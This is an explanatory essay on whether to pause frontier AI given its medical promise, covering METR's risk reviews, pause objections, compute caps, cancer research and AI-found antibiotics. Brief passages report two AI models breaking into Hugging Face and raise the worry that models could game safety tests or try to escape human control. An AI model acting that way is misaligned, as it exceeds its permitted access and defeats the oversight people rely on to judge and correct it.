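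In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They also judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

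This finding supports both sides. It counts against the claim that the models of mid-2026 were already likely to cause a catastrophe. But if people are safe because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model makes them less safe unless safeguards improve as fast. Models may already be becoming less limited. In November, METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that does AI research.

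METR's October reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to judge it, because some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. If that has biased the reviews, the risk is probably higher than METR thinks.

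Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem: researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Models may just have learned to do well on the tests. Supporters of a slowdown take this uncertainty as a reason to wait for better tests. Their opponents can reply that nobody knows how long that would take, and that patients would die in the meantime. Some slowing has already happened without any law requiring it. After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they had slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

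### How a pause could backfire

Even people who take the danger seriously may oppose a pause because they think it would fail or make things worse. The most common objection is that rivals would keep developing AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". If he is right, an American pause would delay American medicine and give China the lead without making anyone safer.

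Supporters of a slowdown mostly agree that no company or country should have to stop alone, so the July letter is about international tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways for each side to check on the other. Such checks are more plausible for AI than for most software, because the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. But no such agreement exists yet.

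Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. That is true only if winning is worth something. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, whoever builds superintelligence first dies with everyone else, so neither government gains by racing, even if the other races. Bessent, however, thinks that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". A deal may therefore depend on both governments coming to believe the danger is real.

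A pause in training might also create a later risk, because chips would keep improving. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every two years, companies could buy four times as much after a four-year pause. They might then train a far more capable model without first building the intermediate ones that researchers could have studied for warning signs. Regulators could prevent this jump by raising a limit on training step by step, or they could also restrict chips and research on algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The second option would hinder medical research more, since drug companies use the same chips.

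Bostrom suggests moving quickly until developers have the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment, and he warns that badly designed pauses "could do more harm than good". During the pause, safety researchers could study the actual system with better AI tools. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes says that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, in 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months could be decisive now because AI agents help safety researchers so much. The weakness of this plan is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

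If only the more careful companies stop, the less careful ones catch up. Londoño makes this point about cyberattacks, arguing that criminals can do a lot with models slightly behind the frontier, so defenders need the best ones to stay ahead. A pause on training would leave defenders with their existing models but let attackers close the gap. Holding every developer to the same rules could prevent this, but that again requires governments to act. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, doubts that the leading companies are the careful ones, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

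The strongest objection to the case for waiting is that a temporary pause could become permanent. The case assumes that a delayed cure still comes, but cures that depend on more advanced AI would never come if the pause never ended. This could happen under the October 2025 statement because nobody has said how many scientists make a "broad consensus" or how much public support is enough, so a determined minority could block progress for decades. Even a 20-year pause would effectively be permanent for someone who is already 80.

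Supporters reply that people can lift a mistaken ban but can't undo an extinction. Many also expect specialised tools to keep producing cures during the ban. Governments could lower the risk that a pause becomes permanent by having it expire unless they vote to renew it. But the pause might then end before the safety problem is solved.

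## The case for advancing medical AI without racing to general AI

Many people who would ban superintelligence expect specialised AI to keep producing cures while the ban lasts. If they are right, patients would lose little from a slowdown, and most of the conflict between medical progress and caution would disappear.

Emilia Javorsky, a doctor and public health researcher, defends this view in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (March 2026). She directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that released the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, so her employer campaigns for a policy that her essay suggests would sacrifice little. She also has a personal reason to want cures. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, she found that only 20% of patients survived for five years, and when she checked again 14 years later, the figure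 was 21.9%.

### What Javorsky thinks holds medicine back

For any obstacle in cancer research, Javorsky asks whether it comes from a shortage of intelligence and, if so, whether today's AI can already deal with it. She thinks a shortage of intelligence is usually not the cause.

Researchers have to measure the human body because they have no rules for it like those of chess, or like the few laws from which physicists can calculate a great deal. Javorsky thinks they measure far too little. She argues that computing can't replace measurement, because simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with enough chips to cover the Earth. That estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a useful model can leave out almost everything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the protein folds.

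Javorsky is more convincing on cancer itself. In 2000 biologists listed six features that cancers share, and by 2022 the list had grown to at least 14. Cells in a single tumour can carry different mutations, so a drug that kills some of them may not kill others. She therefore doubts there will be one cure, and hopes instead for treatments fitted to each patient that keep the disease under control.

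The data are also poor. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and they mostly examine people who are already ill, so nobody has a detailed picture of normal health. Laboratories rarely publish failed experiments. According to Javorsky, up to 70% of biomedical findings don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work, and an AI that learns from the literature will learn its errors too. A writer trained in neuroscience points out in Transformer, a publication about AI, that measuring what is in a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment and researchers can't watch the same cells evolve.

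Money is another obstacle. A company earns more from a drug that patients take for years than from one they take once, which is one reason new antibiotics struggle to reach the market. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of today's AI, repeats Javorsky's example of tanespimycin in *F Cancer*, his reply to the essay. The drug was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was difficult to justify. Javorsky also blames the FDA's rules on evidence, which date from 1962. They require an average benefit across all patients, so a drug that works very well for 30% of them can fail.

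Even a cure may not reach the people who need it. Modern drugs cure about 95% of the hepatitis C patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment, according to sources cited in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026). More intelligent AI would not by itself get the drugs to these patients.

### Her plan

Javorsky calls herself "very bullish on AI" in IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), but thinks investors spend too much on computing and too little on tools for measuring biology. Her plan, which she details further in *The Roadmap Forward*, has three parts.

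She would begin by giving more money to AI tools that already help. Some predict whether a new compound will be toxic by comparing it with compounds whose effects doctors know. Others search approved drugs for new uses, read scans or help run trials.

For cancer research and care, Javorsky wants a national database that links patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes, which the United States doesn't have. She also wants trials that test several drugs at once in patients whose tumours share a marker, and a nonprofit company to take promising but unprofitable drugs through approval. She hopes to cut the cost of CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells to attack a cancer, from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000. Much of that saving could come from making the cells in advance from donors instead of from each patient.

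She ends with ten wider obstacles. She thinks the most valuable technical step would be to find measurements that show early whether a treatment is working, since these could shorten trials that now last a decade. She also proposes paying drug makers for patients who stay in remission instead of for each dose, and letting the FDA approve some drugs provisionally, as long as it withdraws them quickly if later trials fail.

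Her model for collecting data is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years using scans and thousands of other measurements. Ordinary machine learning applied to this data may now be able to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear.

A government could do everything on this list while AI companies raced to build general AI, so the plan is not in itself a reason to slow AI down. But if most of the medical gains would come from these measures, a slowdown would delay less medical progress, which strengthens the case for one.

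### Where the essay goes too far

Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues report in *Cancer statistics, 2025* that the American death rate from cancer fell by 34% between 1991 and 2022. Less smoking explains much of the fall, along with earlier detection and better treatment. These causes support Javorsky's view that progress needs more than clever scientists, but the fall itself doesn't fit her claim that an explosion of medical knowledge has done little to reduce deaths from cancer.

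Her claim that medical knowledge is growing explosively is also doubtful. She says it doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her, later said in a correction that the paper behind the figure gives no method for calculating it. The Center also corrected her claim that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, since doctors can cure hepatitis C and some leukaemias.

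Even a sound figure would do little to undermine Amodei's forecast, which depends on a few major discoveries rather than the number of papers published. He acknowledges most of the limits Javorsky describes, but he thinks AI could find ways around many of them. Javorsky accepts that today's AI can ease some of these limits, since she wants to use it to find early signs of benefit and to run trials faster.

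Marcus agrees with most of the essay but thinks it underrates the need for better algorithms. He believes AI will have to reason much better about chemistry and biology before it can beat cancer. If so, medicine does need more advanced AI, though not necessarily bigger language models.

### How AlphaFold learned

AlphaFold is the best-known success of specialised AI, and Javorsky calls it as much a data story as an AI story. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what can attach to the protein. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take years. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the structures they solve in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. Each entry pairs a sequence of amino acids with the shape it folds into.

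DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaFold on these pairs. The model predicted a shape from each sequence, and training adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and the real structure. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the model also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch once the protein has folded.

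In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every human protein. Biologists could check the predictions with existing methods, and now use them to design drugs. But knowing the shape of every protein would not explain why a tumour spreads, and the Transformer writer notes that there is "no Cancer Data Bank".

AlphaFold therefore supports Javorsky's call for better data more than it supports the idea that specialised AI can do most of what medicine needs. Where no archive exists, someone has to create one, and the Protein Data Bank took half a century to build. Supporters of general-purpose AI think it could speed up that work by choosing and planning the experiments, but someone would still have to carry them out. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology research, which takes dexterity and constant small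 decisions.

### AI in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, specialised software first scored each mammogram for signs of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-scoring images and two read the high-scoring ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

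Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. These "interval cancers" were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did no worse on this measure, and the results confirmed this. Earlier results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters in countries that are short of radiologists.

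Finding cancers earlier may well save lives. Demsas notes that nearly all women whose breast cancer has not spread live at least five years after diagnosis, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of early detection, because a woman diagnosed two years sooner will live two years longer after her diagnosis even if the treatment makes no difference. The Swedish results don't show whether fewer women died.

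The software did not require frontier AI, and a pause would not remove it. Like AlphaFold, it succeeded under favourable conditions, because it was trained on a large collection of mammograms with known outcomes.

### What general-purpose AI has found

Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that progress comes from scientists who build "bespoke models" on carefully chosen data, not from ChatGPT. But since early 2025, general-purpose models have also proposed treatments that worked in laboratory tests.

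*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents based on the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing, at concentrations that doctors could plausibly reach in patients.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, used general-purpose language models to build Robin, a system that proposes treatments and interprets experiments. As Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues report in *Robin* (2025), the system read the research on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results, suggested a follow-up experiment and picked out ripasudil,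 a drug doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. In cell cultures, ripasudil helped the cells clear debris.

Two other projects combined general-purpose and specialised AI. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a team of language-model agents design small antibodies against new coronavirus variants. The agents selected AlphaFold and other specialised tools and produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, two of these bound better to recent variants. In *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) further trained Google's general-purpose model Gemma on gene activity in individual cells. The resulting model predicted that a drug called silmitasertib, together with a low dose of an immune protein, would make some tumour cells easier for the immune system to recognise.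 Tests on human cells confirmed the prediction.

The most striking case from 2026 is the possible gene-editing mechanism that Claude found, which Mion reported.

All of this evidence comes from cells and molecules, and none of it shows a benefit to patients. People also chose the diseases and ran the experiments. Successes get published, so it is hard to know how many proposals failed. Demsas was surprised that Piper, who once imagined AI supplying medicine with hundreds of millions of researchers, is now sceptical about using AI in cancer research. Like Hassabis and Pierson, Piper thinks AI does best where its answers are easy to check.

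The 2025 systems also ran on models that already existed. If a pause began today, laboratories could still use those models and the much better ones trained since. The experiments show that general-purpose AI can help medicine, but they are weaker evidence that medicine needs AI more capable than it has now. That need remains a forecast, although a reasonable one, since better models would probably choose better experiments.

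### Would the limits catch medical AI?

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he has since revised, Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre proposes prohibiting only the AI systems he considers most dangerous, those that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which has at most two of these properties and stays under human control. He thinks this would give people almost everything they want from AI, although he concedes that some cures would take longer. He also admits that developers who push hard on one property tend to increase the others.

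Regulators can't easily measure those properties in advance, so most proposals limit the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rough formula gives the number:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre, has 40 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That agrees with Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts Evo 2's total at about twice that of ESM3, a large model for designing proteins.

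The strictest detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The table compares these and some other limits with the biology models.

| Training operations | Model or rule |
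|---|---|
| About 10^20 to 10^22 | AlphaFold (published comparisons differ) |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues would require approval above this |
| 10^23 | A US order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports on biology models above this |
| 10^24 | ESM3; Scher and colleagues would ban training above this |
| 2 × 10^24 | Evo 2 |
| 10^25 | The EU automatically applies extra duties to general-purpose AI above this |
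| 10^27 | Aguirre would ban training above this |

Whether a compute cap would restrict biology models depends on the proposal. Aguirre's cap is about 450 times the compute used to train Evo 2, and no biology model comes near it. Under the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, ESM3 would be roughly at the limit and Evo 2 would be illegal without an exemption. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four strict limits it lists are 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP, so Evo 2 would exceed only the lowest.

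The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery and diagnosis. An international technical body could also exempt "medical technology" from the training limits and allow training runs above 10^24 under supervision. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. In another version of the treaty, *Article IV*, an exemption would need a two-thirds vote of the governing council. A medical project might therefore have to wait for rival governments to agree.

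Evo 2 might not count as medical technology. It works on the DNA of every kind of organism, and its developers aimed for general abilities instead of tuning it to one task. It also uses a new design that, according to NVIDIA, trains significantly faster than the one behind most language models. The draft would allow only approved techniques in large training runs and would restrict research that greatly reduced the computation needed for general-purpose AI. A more efficient way to learn from DNA might also work for text.

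The limits may also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a regulator who started with Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations and wanted to keep AI at the same ability would have to lower the cap to about 1.4 × 10^24 after six years, which is less than the computation used to train Evo 2. Biology models would benefit from some of the same improvements, so they might need less computation by then. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by restricting research on algorithms, but Marcus thinks medicine needs that kind of research.

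Specialised AI avoids most of the danger of AI escaping human control, but people can still misuse it, so a blanket exemption for biology would be risky. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how the 2023 US executive order set a special reporting threshold for biology models, treating them as more dangerous than other AI. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could place ESM3 under its strictest rules for general-purpose AI, even though the model falls below the automatic threshold. Aguirre likewise thinks an expert virology system should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow.

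General-purpose models already in use pose a different problem. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running them and train them a little further, which would probably allow projects like the one that adapted Gemma. But in 2025, when they wrote this, they thought existing models couldn't do much to advance superintelligence. If models could do that, they say, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train them. METR's November warning about Anthropic's July models concerned this kind of ability. A treaty signed today might therefore restrict medical researchers' use of the best current models too.

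### Chips, people and money

Medical and general-purpose AI use the same hardware. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on more than 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in a commercial data centre. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 such chips to sit in a monitored facility, though laboratories could keep using theirs remotely. Medical researchers would have more paperwork but could continue their work. A ban on large training runs might make chips cheaper for them at first, but in the longer term they would be worse off because the draft also restricts research into better chips.

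If frontier AI research became illegal, some of the people doing it might also move to building medical models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. However, the same organizations often do both kinds of work. AlphaFold, for example, came from a Google-funded laboratory that also builds frontier AI, although Javorsky says that start-ups and universities make the useful medical tools.

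Javorsky argues that AI takes money that could go to cures. She compares the $540 billion that she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget, and she points to a slump in biotechnology investment. But the comparison leaves out what drug companies spend on research, and it counts data centres that also serve programmers and office workers. Investors pay for those data centres because they expect a profit, and if a government stopped them, they might put the money into property or oil. AI also brings some money into medicine. Transformer reports that more than $70 billion went into using AI in the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, and the OpenAI Foundation now funds research on Alzheimer's disease.

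Private investors are also unlikely to pay for much of what Javorsky wants. A national store of cancer data would help every company, including those that didn't pay for it, and an unpatented drug earns little even if it works. Governments and charities would have to fund these things, whether or not anyone slows frontier AI.

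## What AI has done for antibiotics, and what it has not

Antibiotics are a fair test of Javorsky's view because small specialised models have been finding possible new ones since 2020, and private investors have little reason to pay to turn them into medicines. Doctors need new antibiotics because of antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them.

### How many people resistance kills

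Whenever bacteria multiply, some of the copies carry mutations. If a patient is taking an antibiotic, a mutant that survives it can keep multiplying after the other bacteria have died. Heavy use of antibiotics in people and farm animals has made these resistant bacteria common.

The most thorough estimate of deaths involving resistance is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024), which covers 204 countries. It estimates that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. As an illustration of the difference, suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a resistant infection die, and 20 of them would have died even if the bacteria had still responded to drugs. All 30 deaths are associated with resistance, but only the other ten are attributable to it. A new antibiotic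 that worked as well as the old ones used to would prevent those ten.

The same researchers forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050. A British review that began in 2014 gave a much higher forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Many scientists still quote it, as Collins Lab does in *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics*. The lab, run by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has done much of the work on AI and antibiotics.

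New drugs are only part of the remedy, because many people who die of infections need a hospital or a cheap antibiotic more than a new drug. The 2024 study also modelled a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, whose extra outer membrane keeps out many antibiotics. It estimated that these drugs would prevent about 11 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050, while better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent about 92 million deaths. The comparison is rough, because better care would also save people whose infections respond to existing drugs.

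### Searching for antibiotics with AI

In 2012 researchers could buy about a million compounds from commercial suppliers, and now they can order more than 70 billion. Melis Anahtar, a physician-scientist at Massachusetts General Hospital, gives these figures in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* (Nahas). A laboratory that tested 100,000 compounds a week would need more than 13,000 years to get through them all. With AI, researchers can test a small sample and predict the rest:

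1. They add thousands of compounds to bacteria, one at a time, and record which ones stop the bacteria growing.
2. They train a model on the results. It treats each molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds, and learns which arrangements tend to stop growth. For a new molecule it gives a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the molecule will work.
3. They run the model on a much larger library and rank the molecules. They drop any that look poisonous or closely resemble known antibiotics.
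4. They buy or make the most promising ones and test them on bacteria, then in mice. The results can go back into training.

Collins, the computer scientist Regina Barzilay and the microbiologist Jonathan Stokes found halicin this way in 2020. According to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026), they trained their model, Chemprop, on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Halicin, which other scientists had studied as a diabetes treatment, came from a library of about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. It killed several dangerous bacteria in the laboratory, including drug-resistant ones, and cleared infections in mice.

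Stokes later moved to McMaster University in Canada, where his group found abaucin in 2023. Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* how a model picked it from more than 6,500 compounds in a similar library. Abaucin kills *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which infects hospital patients and resists many antibiotics. It spared most of the other bacteria the group tested, so it might do less damage to the helpful ones in a patient's gut. It also controlled wound infections in mice, but the researchers had only applied it directly to the wound.

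Neither halicin nor abaucin has become a medicine. Nature reported that antibiotics found with AI were all still at the preclinical stage, more than five years after the discovery of halicin. Halicin also looks fairly weak against some of the bacteria that worry doctors most. *Halicin* (2025), a study of resistant bacteria from Moroccan patients, found that stopping their growth took 16 to 64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre. Abaucin stops the growth of its target bacterium at about 2 micrograms per millilitre. The weaker a drug is, the more of it a patient has to take, and the harder it is to find a dose that is both effective and safe.

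AI's contribution to these two discoveries is easy to exaggerate, since a laboratory can test 6,500 compounds on bacteria without it. Stokes's group found another drug candidate, enterololin, by testing about 10,000 compounds directly. Enterololin kills gut bacteria common in people with Crohn's disease. The researchers used AI only afterwards, to predict which protein the drug attaches to, and laboratory tests quickly confirmed the prediction. AI saves far more work when the library contains millions of compounds.

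### Designing molecules from scratch

Even 70 billion compounds are a tiny fraction of the molecules that could exist. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI to invent new compounds. They worked on the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea and on *Staphylococcus aureus*, which infects skin and wounds and is best known for its drug-resistant form, MRSA. For each bacterium, they already had a scoring model trained on about 39,000 compounds they had tested in the laboratory.

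Their first approach began with fragments, small pieces from which chemists can build a whole molecule. The team scored more than 45 million fragments. They removed those that looked toxic to human cells, those with chemical groups known to cause trouble, and those that resembled existing antibiotics, because bacteria that resist a drug may well resist its close relatives. To measure resemblance, software lists the structural features of two molecules and calculates:

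similarity = number of features both molecules have / number of features at least one of them has

The score is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A fragment had to score below 0.5 against each of 559 known antibacterial compounds.

To check the method, the researchers tested 66 existing compounds that contained the surviving fragments. Seven stopped gonorrhoea bacteria from growing, and two of them shared a fragment. Two programs then built new molecules around that fragment. One randomly added, swapped or deleted groups of atoms and kept the highest-scoring versions for the next round. The other extended the fragment atom by atom, having learned from 1.7 million known molecules how atoms usually fit together.

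In the second approach, one program started from ammonia, methane or water instead of a fragment, and the other started from nothing.

The team reports more than 36 million designs. It made 24 of them, and seven worked. These totals leave out a mostly failed first attempt to design drugs against *S. aureus* from a fragment. Chemists couldn't make those designs at a reasonable cost, so the team shortened the fragment and tried again. The table includes the second attempt.

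| | Gonorrhoea, from a fragment | *S. aureus*, from a shortened fragment | *S. aureus*, no fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 7.5 million | 18.3 million | 29.0 million |
| Left after computer filters | 963 | 9,684 | 4,831 |
| Made and tested | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| Stopped bacteria growing | 1 | 1 (barely) | 6 |
| Best compound | NG1 | – | DN1 |

Counting the failed attempt, eight of the 40 compounds the team made had some effect, so the success rate was 20% instead of 29%. That is still impressive for molecules nobody had made before.

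The main obstacle was making the compounds. For gonorrhoea, the researchers chose 80 designs to send to suppliers. Chemists tried to make 27 of them and succeeded with two. Collins told Nature that the number his team could test was "frustratingly small".

NG1 stops gonorrhoea bacteria at 0.5 micrograms per millilitre. Killing half of the human cells in a dish took at least 50 times that concentration. NG1 seems to block LptA, a protein that the bacteria need to build their outer membrane and that no approved drug targets. In infected mice, five doses within a day left about a thousandth as many bacteria as in untreated mice. DN1 reduced MRSA in the skin wounds of mice about tenfold, roughly as well as the existing antibiotic fusidic acid.

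Only nine mice received NG1, and only six received DN1. The researchers applied both drugs directly to the infected tissue and measured the bacteria about a day after infection. So nobody yet knows whether either drug would work as a pill or injection, or whether it would be safe in people.

### What 2026 has added

Anahtar, Collins and others published another search for gonorrhoea drugs in June 2026. They tested 38,650 compounds, trained a model on the results and used it to search about 6 million more, according to Boettner's *Machine-learning how to overcome antibiotic-resistant gonorrhea*. The model picked out 213 candidates, and further tests narrowed these to two that killed resistant strains without obvious toxicity.

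One of the two, A1, blocks an enzyme that the bacteria need to build their cell wall, and it lowered the number of bacteria in infected mice. The other, MP20, lowered the number of bacteria in a small device lined with human vaginal cells. Because gonorrhoea also infects the throat and rectum, the team still has to find out whether the drugs can reach those places through the bloodstream. Anahtar says A1 needs more chemical work before it could become a medicine.

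In September a team led by Pedro Ballester at Imperial College London reported a search for drugs against *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. According to pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (2026), the team used three AI models to choose 11 candidates from almost 7,000 approved or experimental drugs. Nine of them strongly slowed the bacteria's growth in the laboratory. The most promising was thiostrepton, which also worked against strains resistant to several drugs. But the models didn't discover a new antibiotic. Thiostrepton dates from the 1950s, vets already use it, and scientists have long known that it kills related bacteria.

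Other groups are working on the chemistry problem. Stokes's group built SyntheMol-RL, which designs molecules only from ingredients and reactions that chemists can use, and can choose from nearly 46 billion such compounds. AZoLifeSciences' *AI Designs New Antibiotics That Reduce MRSA Infections In Mice* (2026) reports that one of SyntheMol-RL's designs reduced MRSA in mouse wounds.

César de la Fuente at the University of Pennsylvania avoids much of the problem by designing peptides, short chains of amino acids that laboratories can routinely make. His team has made about 100 AI-designed peptides, and about 86% of them worked against at least one microbe in tests. But most antibiotics are small molecules, partly because the body tends to break peptides down quickly.

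### Has any reached patients?

No AI-discovered antibiotic is known to have entered a human trial. Barzilay told Nature that "we still don't really have a new antibiotic". A few cases are close enough to be mistaken for exceptions.

In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient had received phages designed by its AI model. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and are not antibiotics in the usual sense. *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (Bender, 2026) reports that the patient's *E. coli* infection resisted both antibiotics and existing phages. The new phages eliminated the patient's bacteria in laboratory tests. But the company has not said whether the patient got better (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*, 2026), and treating one person can't take the place of a trial.

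Peptilogics, which uses AI to design peptides, has raised $78 million and is moving an antibacterial peptide into a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of CARB-X, a nonprofit partnership that funds early work on antibiotics. But the peptide goes back to research at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 2000s, long before today's AI tools.

NG1 and DN1 may be the next to try. Phare Bio, a nonprofit that Collins co-founded, is modifying them to make them suitable for people. When the research came out in August 2025, pharmaphorum's *AI could lead to 'golden age' of antibiotics* reported that this would take one to two years. The Canadian company Stoked Bio (2026) announced in February that it had licensed enterololin, partly as a possible treatment for Crohn's disease.

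### The antibiotics that did arrive

While these projects were in the laboratory, companies brought out new antibiotics found without AI. Regulators recently approved zoliflodacin and gepotidacin for gonorrhoea, the first drugs from new classes to treat it in more than 30 years. AstraZeneca's chemists found zoliflodacin more than a decade ago. Anahtar expects gonorrhoea to become resistant to both drugs if doctors use them widely, because it has become resistant to earlier drugs within five to ten years.

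Abaucin also has a competitor against the bacterium it targets. The FDA has approved sulbactam-durlobactam, which combines an old drug with a new one that protects it from the bacterium's defences. Miller, Moussa and McLeod (2024), in *Characterization of Acinetobacter baumannii-calcoaceticus complex isolates and microbiological outcome*, summarise its Phase 3 trial in patients with serious resistant infections. Patients who took it were no more likely to die within 28 days than patients who took colistin, an older drug of last resort, and more of them recovered. All three worked for the company that developed sulbactam-durlobactam.

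Roche is testing another drug, zosurabalpin, which attacks the same microbe in a new way. In 2024, BioWorld credited its discovery to an "old-fashioned screening approach". Freethink's *Superbug-killing antibiotic is now in human trials* reported that people were already taking it. The Swiss company Basilea is ahead of NG1 with BAL2420, which also blocks LptA. It gave the drug to a first volunteer in March 2026, according to European Biotechnology's *Basilea lands US$6m CARB X boost for novel antibiotic*. Basilea has not presented BAL2420 as an AI discovery.

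The approved drugs had a long head start, so their approval doesn't show that older methods are better. Halicin, an antibiotic that AI found in 2020, would still be waiting for approval at the usual pace, but it should have been in human trials by now and isn't.

### Why a successful antibiotic can ruin its maker

Patients take antibiotics only briefly, which limits sales. When a new antibiotic works against resistant bacteria, doctors try to reserve it for patients whom nothing else can help, because wider use would breed resistance to it too. This is good medicine, but it leaves the company with very few sales.

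If hospitals give such a drug to 5,000 patients a year and pay $4,000 for each, the company takes in $20 million a year. Sertkaya and colleagues found that developing a drug against infections costs $378.7 million on average. Even if making and selling the drug cost nothing, it would take about 19 years of sales to recover that amount, and by then the patent would probably have run out.

Collins says in *AI Discovered Antibiotics*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that an antibiotic costs as much to develop as a cancer drug. Sertkaya and colleagues found that it costs about a third as much, but even that is too much for a drug that hardly anyone buys. Collins points out that several companies went bankrupt after winning approval. Achaogen, for example, got its antibiotic plazomicin approved in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

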